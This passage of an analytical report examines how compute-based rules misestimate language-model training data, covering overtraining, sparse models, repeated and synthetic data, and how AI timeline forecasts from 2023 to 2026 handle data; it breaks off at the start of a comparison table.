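Llama 3 8B took about a quarter more compute than Chinchilla but processed 11 times as many tokens. For the compute Llama 3 8B used, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model with 77 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the text Meta used.

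Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 33 billion parameters trained on 660 billion tokens would have the same predicted loss as Llama 3 8B with less than a fifth of the training compute. However, it would use 5 × 10¹⁰ more FLOP for every token it processed. By this rough estimate, Llama 3 8B's lower compute per token makes up for its extra training compute after about 12 trillion tokens of use. The true figure is probably higher, since formulas of this kind overestimate the benefit of extra text at such high ratios of tokens to parameters.

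### Models that use few of their parameters at a time

Sparse models also weaken the link between training compute and dataset size. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router scores parallel blocks, or experts, for each token and sends the token through only the highest-scoring few. Training compute is therefore about 6 × active parameters × tokens, where active parameters are those used for each token. A developer can add experts, and so increase total parameters, with little change in compute per token.

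DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The 20-to-1 rule gives 3.3 trillion tokens for this compute, too low by a factor of 4.5. Dividing the compute by six times the total number of parameters gives an even lower estimate, 0.8 trillion.

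Its larger successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 384 experts in each layer, and each token passes through six of them plus one that all tokens share. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters are active, and it trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For that much compute, the rule gives 5.7 trillion tokens.

The smaller version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens. By the same formula, it used about a quarter less compute than DeepSeek-V3 but processed more than twice as many tokens.

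These models may not be overtrained. DeepSeek-V3 had 400 tokens per active parameter and V4-Pro had 673, but per total parameter they had 22 and 21, close to the 20 that the 2022 rule recommends. Researchers who study sparse models may apply the rule to active parameters, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) does, but DeepMind derived it from models in which every parameter is active. The best ratio for a sparse model could therefore differ from 20 whichever parameters are counted. Developers may have used many tokens per active parameter to make the models cheaper to run, or simply because this is a good way to train a sparse model.

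*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a pair of models from November 2026 that comes close to isolating the effect of sparsity. Researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained both on the same 21.9 trillion tokens with the same settings. The dense model has 32 billion parameters. The sparse one has 36 billion but activates fewer than 5 billion for each token, so it used about a seventh of the compute. Late in pretraining, it scored only 1.2 to 3.7 points lower on four standard tests. Estimating dataset size from compute with the 20-to-1 rule would give 3.8 trillion tokens for the dense model and 1.4 trillion for the sparse one, though both were trained on 21.9 trillion.

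### Repeated data

Overtraining and sparsity make the rule underestimate the number of tokens processed. Repetition makes the rule overestimate the amount of unique data, because repetition adds training tokens and compute but no new data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that Chinchilla's formula doesn't account for repetition.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how quickly repeated text loses its value. They trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, for as many as 1,500 epochs. In one comparison, they trained two models with 8.7 billion parameters, one for four passes over 44 billion tokens and the other for one pass over 178 billion. Both runs used the same compute, and the loss was only 0.5 percent higher with repeated text.

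They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

D_eff = U + U × k* × (1 − e^(−k/k*))

U is the number of unique tokens, k is the number of extra passes after the first, and k* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. For small k, the formula gives nearly U × (1 + k), so a repeated token is worth almost as much as a new one. As k grows, the exponential vanishes and the effective data approaches 16 times U:

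| Epochs | Compute, relative to one epoch | Effective data, relative to U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | No limit | 16 |

A developer with little text can still benefit from a great deal of compute. With 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got their best results using around 7,000 times the compute of the model that would be optimal for a single pass. Inferring dataset size from that compute with the 20-to-1 rule would give more than 80 times as much text as they had.

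The formula implies that another epoch can never do harm, but in the experiments the loss eventually rose. Muennighoff and colleagues noticed this and expected that better safeguards against overfitting would prevent the rise.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) noted that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year while web text grows by about 3 percent. They asked how a developer with unlimited compute should train on a fixed amount of text, which they set at 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, too many epochs or too many parameters raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

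The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update and makes a model less likely to memorise its training text. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. The fitted curve approaches a loss of 3.43 as model size goes to infinity.

Training several models separately on the same text and averaging their outputs worked better than training a single model. Three models of 300 million parameters each beat the 3.43 that one infinitely large model would reach. Using larger models and more of them gave a predicted limit that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much data to match. A single small model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83 percent of the benefit, so a developer would not have to run all the models afterwards.

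The 5.17-fold gain is an extrapolation to infinite compute, and 200 million tokens is tiny by current standards. Kim and colleagues fitted trends that suggest the gain persists with more text, but the largest training runs are far larger than their experiments.

Estimates of dataset size from compute would be far off for models trained with these methods. Suppose a developer trained eight models of 300 million parameters for 16 epochs each on the 200 million tokens. This would take about 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. From that figure, the 20-to-1 rule would give an estimate of 12 billion tokens, about 60 times the amount of unique text.

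The newest measurements show repeated text losing its value sooner than the 2023 formula implies. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each repeated run with actual single-epoch runs of the same model. If four epochs on a billion tokens reach the same loss as one epoch on 3 billion, for example, the 3 billion repeated tokens did the work of 2 billion new ones, so each was worth two thirds of a new token. They found that:

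- Tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of new ones.
- The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300.
- With the amount of unique text fixed, larger models tolerated fewer epochs. The best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

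By the 2023 formula, repeated tokens are still worth 63 percent of new ones on average after 16 epochs. Part of the gap comes from the method, because a formula based on effective data can't describe a run that ends with a higher loss than a single epoch would have given. About a quarter of Chai and Xiong's repeated runs that allowed the comparison ended this way.

For 500 million unique tokens, their fitted law predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, extra compute makes the model worse however the developer divides it between parameters and epochs. For the compute used at that point, the 20-to-1 rule estimates 2.9 billion tokens, which is close to the 2.7 billion processed but almost six times the number of unique tokens.

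Chai and Xiong kept the same training settings throughout, so stronger weight decay might raise the limit, as it did for Kim and colleagues. Chai and Xiong's main experiments also used models with at most 361 million parameters.

How much repetition a model tolerates also depends on its design and the stage of training. Sparse models overfit more to repeated data than dense ones with the same number of active parameters, according to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026). This is a drawback for developers who use sparsity to train on more tokens. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when models are later fine-tuned on long written-out reasoning, several passes over a small set of examples can beat one pass over a larger set for the same compute.

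### Generated data and reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly use compute to generate training data as well as to train models on it. Of the roughly 22 trillion tokens used to train most of the K2-Horizon models, about 10 trillion are synthetic, or written by other models. The synthetic text includes worked mathematics, reasoning about code and rewritten versions of existing text.

The 6ND formula counts the compute used to train on these synthetic tokens but not the compute used to generate them. A generator with G active parameters uses about 2G FLOP per token. If a generator with 32 billion active parameters had produced all 10 trillion tokens, it would have used 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than pretraining the sparse K2-Horizon model took. Several models use the same synthetic text, so there is also no single correct way to divide the compute for generating it among them.

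In reinforcement learning, a pretrained model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The compute has three parts:

total = 6N × (tokens trained on) + 2N × (tokens generated) + grading

If the developer keeps one attempt in four for training, each token trained on takes 6N of compute for the training and 8N for generating four tokens, or 14N before any grading. Grading takes almost no compute when a program checks a numerical answer, but more when another model judges an essay. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek has V4 itself write an assessment of each attempt, which generates still more tokens.

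DeepSeek also trains specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trains one final model to match their predictions on text the final model writes. Whether the specialists' compute belongs in the final model's total is a matter of convention.

More compute produces more data, as it did with AlphaGo Zero's self-generated games, and this makes "dataset size" ambiguous. Suppose people collect 10,000 problems and a model makes 1,000 attempts at each, with 10,000 tokens per attempt. The dataset could be the 10,000 problems, the 10 million attempts, or the 100 billion tokens in those attempts. The size of a synthetic text dataset is similarly ambiguous, because ten rewrites of one encyclopedia article contain about ten times as many unique tokens as the original but few new facts.

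Few developers publish how much of their compute goes into training after pretraining. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed that reinforcement learning and other later training for its Composer 1.5 model used more compute than pretraining the underlying model. More than half of the total therefore went into stages that the 20-to-1 rule was not meant to cover. If later training uses as much compute as pretraining, the total doubles and the rule gives 41 percent more tokens, even though the pretraining dataset is no larger.

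A specialised coding model built on an existing base is weak evidence that later training now uses more compute than pretraining at the leading companies generally, although Digital Applied takes it as a sign of this. The balance seems to vary, judging by K2-Horizon's largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, 23.6 billion of them active. Pretraining covered 15.1 trillion tokens and the final fine-tuning on demonstrations about 330 billion, so by the 6ND formula the fine-tuning took about 2 percent as much compute. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days, measured along the longest chain of runs, but its share of compute can't be calculated without the number of chips.

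The direction of the change is clearer than the amounts involved. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from scaling up pretraining, which OpenAI increased a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, to adding large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model. A trend line through the total compute of older and newer models therefore combines different mixes of training.

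An estimate based on a company's whole computing budget would be even less accurate. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for only a small share of what OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spend on research and development compute.

### Actual and inferred tokens

The table compares the number of tokens developers say they used in pretraining with the number the 20-to-1 rule gives for the same compute. Compute is six times the active parameters times the actual tokens. The figures for Llama 3 8B come from Sardana and colleagues. Those for Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee AI, come from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The DeepSeek-V4 and K2-Horizon figures come from their developers' reports, and the rest come from Epoch AI's table.

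| Model | Active parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Actual tokens | Inferred tokens | Actual / inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 trillion | 3.5 trillion | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 15 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 9.7 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 15 trillion | 4.6 trillion | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 15.6 trillion | 11.2 trillion | 1.4 |
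| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 trillion | 4.5 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 15.5 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 4.9 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 14 trillion | 3.0 trillion | 4.7 |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 13 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 17 trillion | 2.1 trillion | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 32 trillion | 2.9 trillion | 11.1 |
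| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 33 trillion | 5.7 trillion | 5.8 |
| K2-Horizon 32B (2026) | 32.2 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 21.9 trillion | 3.8 trillion | 5.8 |
| K2-Horizon 36B (2026) | 4.7 billion | 6.1 × 10²³ | 21.9 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 15.3 |
| K2-Horizon 375B (2026) | 23.6 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 15.1 trillion | 2.7 trillion | 5.7 |

The three Llama models were trained on almost the same amount of text, but their compute differs by a factor of more than 50. Across all the models from 2024 onwards, compute varies by a factor of about 60 and token count by a factor of only 2.4. In this group, release year predicts the amount of data better than compute does.

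Even actual token counts aren't fully comparable, because developers divide text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose tokens can span several words. The model was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, but the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared.

The table also includes only models with downloadable weights whose developers have published both a parameter count and a token count. Many releases lack one of these counts. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), but those figures aren't enough to calculate its training compute or token count.

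Some published token counts may be estimates derived from compute. Epoch AI's table lists about 29 trillion tokens for Mistral Large 2 without quoting its developer, and the figure matches the result of applying C = 6ND to the compute estimate beside it. The comparison would be circular for such a model, so the table above excludes Mistral Large 2.

Developers may publish a token total without disclosing what the tokens were. The Decoder noted that DeepSeek's report on V4 names no specific datasets. DeepSeek describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, so training on 33 trillion was about one pass overall. But outsiders can't tell how often DeepSeek repeated particular sources or how much of the text came from other models. K2-Horizon's developers, by contrast, released their pretraining data.

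The models missing from the table probably differ from those in it. Developers who release weights have a particular reason to overtrain, because many of their users run the models on limited hardware. Llama 3.1 405B, which used the most compute of any model in the table, is also the closest to the 20-to-1 rule among those released since 2024. The largest closed models may also be closer to the rule, or they may be as sparse as DeepSeek's and much further from it.

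## How forecasts from 2023 to 2026 treat data

Most forecasters kept compute as their main input while developers were changing how much text they used with a given amount of compute. Forecasters usually adjusted compute for progress in algorithms, and the adjusted figure is called effective compute. Epoch AI includes better filtering of training data in this adjustment, so a forecast of effective compute can include some progress in data without a separate figure for it.

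### Davidson's takeoff model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long AI would take to go from readily automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to automating all of them. In his model, the effective compute used to train a system determines how many tasks it can do, and automation then speeds up further progress. According to Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, better AI attracts more investment and speeds up hardware research, so developers can afford more compute and train better AI.

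The slides' definition of effective compute has no term for data. But the model uses an estimate of the effective compute required for full automation, which Davidson made with the biological anchors method, and that method includes a data requirement. In the rest of the model, the simulated developers buy chips and improve algorithms but never have to collect training data.

The model's output can't be converted into a dataset size either. Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundredfold rise in effective compute requires ten times as much text if it comes from more FLOP, but perhaps no more text if it comes entirely from better algorithms.

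With Davidson's settings, the model predicted that AI would be able to do all cognitive tasks in 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. With updated figures, his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### The direct approach

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) starts from the Chinchilla formula instead of comparisons with the brain. If E, the part of the loss that no model can remove, is the unpredictability of human writing, then a model's loss above E measures how far its predictions are from the way people write. According to *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a model only has to get close enough to E that an expert could not tell its work from a person's over a long stretch of text. If the task is writing scientific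 papers, such a model could presumably do the science.

On average, each token shifts a perfect judge's log-odds by the model's excess loss, L − E. Reaching odds of ten to one takes a total shift of ln 10, or about 2.3, so a perfect judge would need about 100 tokens to identify a model with an excess loss of 0.023. Human judges are worse at this, and one who needed ten times as much text would take about 1,000 tokens.

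With the corrected Chinchilla constants, an excess loss of 0.023 requires about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 250 trillion training tokens. For the model to pass for human over 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000, its excess loss must be a tenth as large. That takes about 400,000 times as much compute and 540 times as much text, or 130 quadrillion tokens.

Data is therefore part of the requirement, but the forecast leaves it out when estimating dates. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* compares the compute requirement with trends in compute and algorithms, and projects that these trends will lead to AI with dramatic economic effects within several decades. Anyone who treats the compute requirement as an upper bound has to assume that enough text exists to train with that much compute.

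Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives a 47 percent probability of transformative AI before 2043. In the comments, its author centered a personal estimate on around 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about a factor of 1,000. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10³² FLOP corresponds to 18 quadrillion tokens, and one standard deviation either way gives a range from 580 trillion to 580 quadrillion tokens.

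### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner (2024) made the simplest version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*. He counted the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) by which effective compute had grown, extended the trend, and concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He expected physical compute and better algorithms each to add about half an order of magnitude a year. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as writing out its reasoning or searching the web.

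Half an order of magnitude a year adds up to 100 times as much physical compute from 2023 to 2027. The largest models at the start of that period, such as GPT-4, used around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the estimate that Villalobos and colleagues cite. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much compute corresponds to 13 trillion tokens, and 100 times as much compute would take 130 trillion. This is also their estimate of all the text in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind most open datasets, before quality filtering.

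*Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1* lists running out of data as one of the two main obstacles Aschenbrenner discusses. He expected companies to need new algorithmic ideas to get past it, and their results to diverge depending on who found them. But his count already includes half an order of magnitude a year from algorithms. If researchers put some of their effort into making up for missing text, they may have less left for those efficiency gains.

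### Estimating the stock of human text

Other forecasters treat data as a separate limit. The main estimate comes from the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?*, in which Villalobos and colleagues calculated how much text people have made public and when training would use all of it.

"Will We Run Out of Data?" (2024) first estimates how much text is on the web pages that search engines index. It estimates that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the central values give about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, gives a median of 510 trillion.

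| Source | Median estimate (tokens) | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |
| Images, converted to tokens | 300 trillion | not estimated |
| Video, converted to tokens | 1,350 trillion | not estimated |

The figure for the whole web comes from the number of internet users and how much they write. It includes private messages and posts on closed platforms, each around a quadrillion tokens. Using this text would violate people's privacy, and no single developer could get all of it. Even with it, the stock would last only about a year and a half longer.

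Not all indexed text is useful, but developers can repeat the good part. From experiments with filtering, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that training could use 10 to 40 percent of web text without much loss of performance. They also assumed that repetition makes the remaining text worth 3 to 5 times its size. Taking the geometric middle of each range:

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion effective tokens

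"Will we run out of data?" also projects demand to estimate when training data will run short. Among about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, dataset size grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 95 percent range of 1.9 to 3.0. The forecast gives equal weight to this trend and to a projection from compute, since datasets can't keep growing at the old rate if compute growth slows. The stock of data grows by at most 10 percent a year. Projected demand reaches the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

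Paying people to write more would hardly help. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

### From a stock of text to a limit on compute

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) considers data alongside electric power, chip production and the "latency wall", a limit set by unavoidable delays inside a training run. To compare data with the other constraints, one has to express it in FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20, so

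C = 6ND = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D²

For 400 trillion tokens, this gives 0.3 × (4 × 10¹⁴)² = 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which matches the 5 × 10²⁸ that Villalobos and colleagues report. Because D is squared, doubling the usable tokens quadruples the compute they can support, so 800 trillion tokens would raise the limit to 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Squaring also magnifies the uncertainty. The top of the range for the indexed web is 16 times the bottom, which becomes a factor of 260 in compute. But compute growing fourfold a year increases that much in four years, so a forecast can give a fairly precise date for reaching the limit on compute even when the limit itself is very uncertain.

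The number of tokens per parameter matters as well, and developers have been raising it:

| Tokens per parameter | Compute supported by 400 trillion tokens (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla rule) | 4.8 × 10²⁸ |
| 100 (overtrained fivefold) | 9.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 673 (per active parameter, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |

Villalobos and colleagues give a limit of about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for fivefold overtraining, somewhat below the figure in the second row. They expect developers who overtrain that much to run out of data a year sooner.

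*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concludes that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be feasible by the end of the decade. By the same formula, a run of that size needs about 820 trillion tokens, twice the effective stock of public text. The conclusion therefore depends on developers finding other data, such as images, video or generated text, or using less data per parameter.

Developers who reach this limit can still put more compute into larger models. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of how much that helps once text stops growing at 400 trillion tokens:

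| Actual compute, relative to the limit | Compute needed for the same loss if text were plentiful |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 times |
| 100 times | 25 times |
| 1,000 times | 47 times |
| Unlimited | 83 times |

Another tenfold increase in compute would lose little of its value to the shortage of text. But five years of fourfold annual growth, about 1,000 times the compute, would achieve only as much as three years of such growth with plentiful text. These figures extrapolate the formula to millions of times the compute of the training runs it is based on, so only the general pattern is reliable.

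### The limit compared with recent datasets

Disclosed datasets have grown about 1.5-fold a year, more slowly than the forecast rate of 2.4-fold. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At the forecast rate, the largest datasets would have reached about 86 trillion tokens in 2026, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest disclosed run covered here, used 33 trillion.

Datasets would reach 400 trillion tokens in about 2029 if growth returned to 2.4-fold, or in about 2032 at 1.5-fold. Both dates are within Villalobos and colleagues' range but later than their median. Closed models may have used far more text than these, but token counts overstate the use of human writing, since nearly half of the K2-Horizon training text came from other models.

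*Slowdown After 2028* argues that developers can't afford to keep increasing pretraining compute at the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, and that natural text will also run out around then. If compute growth slows, demand for data grows more slowly too, so a forecaster who allowed for separate delays from compute and data would count part of the same slowdown twice.

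Epoch AI has become less worried about data. Its *AI in 2030* (2025) argues that growth in compute, data, investment, hardware and energy can all continue to 2030. It lists regulation, investor sentiment, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research as the most credible reasons for a change of pace, but not data.

### AI 2027 and the trend in task length

In 2025, many forecasters turned from compute to a direct measure of what AI can do: the time horizons estimated by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. A system's 50 percent time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system has a 50 percent chance of completing. On METR's software tasks, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

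*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, relied partly on this trend. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder. They defined this as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. They started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent reliability in March 2025 and assumed it was doubling every 4.5 months.

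Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half, or 250 working hours. Reaching that from 15 minutes takes ten doublings, which would take 45 months at a constant pace and end in December 2028. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, all ten would take 29 months and end in August 2027. The full model also adjusts for AI speeding up research and for the cost and speed of the systems. Lifland required a horizon of ten years. The model gave both forecasters a median date in 2027, but corrections a month later moved Lifland's to 2029.

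The basic extrapolation uses calendar time and includes neither compute nor data. It therefore assumes that whatever drove the past trend, including any growth in training data, will continue or be replaced. The other method projects scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to overcome the remaining obstacles. One obstacle is working without tests or other outside feedback. Lifland estimated that overcoming this would take six months of progress at the 2024 rate, but did not estimate how much training data or how many practice tasks it would take.

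AI 2027's separate *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year, and that its use would shift from pretraining towards post-training, research and generating synthetic data. More compute would then let a company produce more data, but the forecast treats generating that data as a use of chips and doesn't assess its quality.

### Task length predicted from compute

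Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connected METR's trend to compute again. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, and progress in algorithms depends on the compute available for experiments. If both kinds of compute grow at a steady rate, so do algorithms and the time horizon. The forecast is then a simple proportion:

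future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen. One forecast applied this to OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows after about 2028. A time horizon of one month at 50 percent reliability would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80 percent reliability, it would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests.

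The model assumes that experiments depend more on compute than on researchers, which rules out a runaway acceleration driven by AI researchers alone. It has no variable for data, but the test of the model includes an assumption about data.

Whitfill and colleagues plotted time horizon against training compute for models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, estimating most horizons from benchmark scores instead of testing the models directly. On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to straight lines but levelled off at the top. The researchers suggest this happened because Meta trained all three Llama models on the same text, so the larger models used more compute but no more data. They think developers probably kept the ratio of data to parameters closer to constant for the models in METR's main sample.

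To correct for this, they replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss under the Chinchilla formula. With the corrected constants, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters in the Llama family is a 28-fold increase in compute instead of 9-fold, and going from 70 to 405 billion is 10-fold instead of 6-fold. In their version, a single slope explained 95 percent of the variation within families and benchmarks, up from 91 percent.

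The forecast of task length from compute holds only if developers stay about equally far from the optimal split between data and parameters, which developers of open models have not done. METR's sample consists largely of closed models, whose ratios of data to parameters outsiders can't check. If text ran out and compute kept growing, each increase in compute would add less to task length, as it did in the Llama family.

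Whitfill and colleagues tested what happens if returns to compute diminish. A one-week horizon would then come seven years later than on the simple trend, instead of two years later. The test shows how sensitive the date is to the kind of slowdown a data shortage would cause, though it wasn't meant to model one.

### The AI Futures Model and its 2026 updates

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its calendar-time extrapolation with a simulation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses METR's trend to estimate the effective compute needed to reach an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. It then projects compute, the number of researchers and how much AI speeds up their work. Its median date for a superhuman coder is three to five years later than the April model's.

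The model doesn't represent data separately. According to Eli Lifland, one of its developers, it implicitly assumes that any progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. He thought modelling data would probably make the forecast slightly later, at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. He moved his own median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, partly for this reason and partly to allow for unknown mistakes. It is unclear how much of that year and a half is due to data.

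Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, saw difficulty learning from little data as one of the two most plausible weaknesses of current methods. But he thought far larger versions of current systems might automate nearly all AI research anyway. They would have to train on many more kinds of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks and their graders), including some with much longer tasks. The simulation does not include the number of these environments or the cost of building them.

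By August 2026, the project no longer relied on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also estimated the effective compute required for an Automated Coder from AI companies' revenue and from coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. A simplified version of the uplift method uses three numbers, which Kokotajlo estimated as a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one. The uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. This version extrapolates in calendar time and has no input for compute or data.

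The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred that AI had multiplied the rate of progress by 1.7. Less than 4 percent of even Kokotajlo's earlier simulations had reached that level by November 2026. Among the simulations that matched it, the median date for an AI able to replace all human AI researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and all of the forecasters now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

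An observed speed-up already reflects the data that developers had at the time, including any shortage, which is an advantage over a forecast from compute. But extending the speed-up assumes that the supply of useful tasks and feedback will keep up with faster research. The forecast covers only about a year, so a gradual shortage of web text matters much less to it than it did to forecasts for 2040 or 2050. A shortage of long tasks with reliable graders could matter sooner.

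### The case for leaving data out

Forecasters have given several reasons for omitting data. One is that compute explains most of the progress. Epoch AI calls the availability of useful compute the most important factor in its compute-based framework, and expects this to remain true. Another is that developers will find substitutes once data becomes scarce. Even Villalobos and colleagues, who treat public text as a limit, think that synthetic data, data from other fields and more efficient learning will probably overcome it. They also cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who estimated a 10 percent chance that a lack of data would stop AI from scaling.

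So far, events have mostly supported these forecasters. Nardo calculated that text would run out between 2023 and 2025, but those dates have passed, and developers have since trained on ten times the supply assumed in 2022. Forecasts that ignored data erred in both directions. Davidson's model, the biological anchors and the AI Futures Project's forecasts of August 2026 gave dates that now look too late, while *AI 2027* was somewhat too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had been about 65 percent as fast as it predicted, and they later raised this estimate to 75 percent.

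Developers avoided a data shortage by filtering text better, repeating it, generating more and paying people to write and grade tasks, so this record doesn't show that data was unimportant. A forecast of effective compute includes much of the benefit of this work, so it can get the total right without identifying what produced it. Forecasters also can't use a model without a data variable to trace its errors to data. When the AI Futures Project explained why its forecast had moved by up to five years, it cited research automation, compute, labour and the time-horizon parameters, all of which are in its models.

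The argument for substitutes is also weaker for reinforcement learning than for web text. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale* discusses a claim that companies have greatly increased the compute for reinforcement learning but used it on poor environments, so good environments would produce a jump in ability. If that is right, compute has recently been a bad guide to the amount of useful training data; if not, better environments will help less than their supporters expect. Either way, forecasters would need a measure of how many good environments exist, and none of these forecasts includes one.

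### Classifying the forecasts

The table classes data as absent if the calculation doesn't use it and nothing in the method ties data to compute. It classes data as implied by compute if the forecast relies on a past relation between compute and performance that would change if data stopped growing. Data is a requirement if the forecast calculates how much a system needs, and a limit if the forecast compares that need with a supply. A few cases are debatable. Aschenbrenner, for example, discusses a data shortage at length but leaves it out of his count.

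| Forecast | Main input | Treatment of data | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend (2018) | Compute | Absent | Nothing stated |
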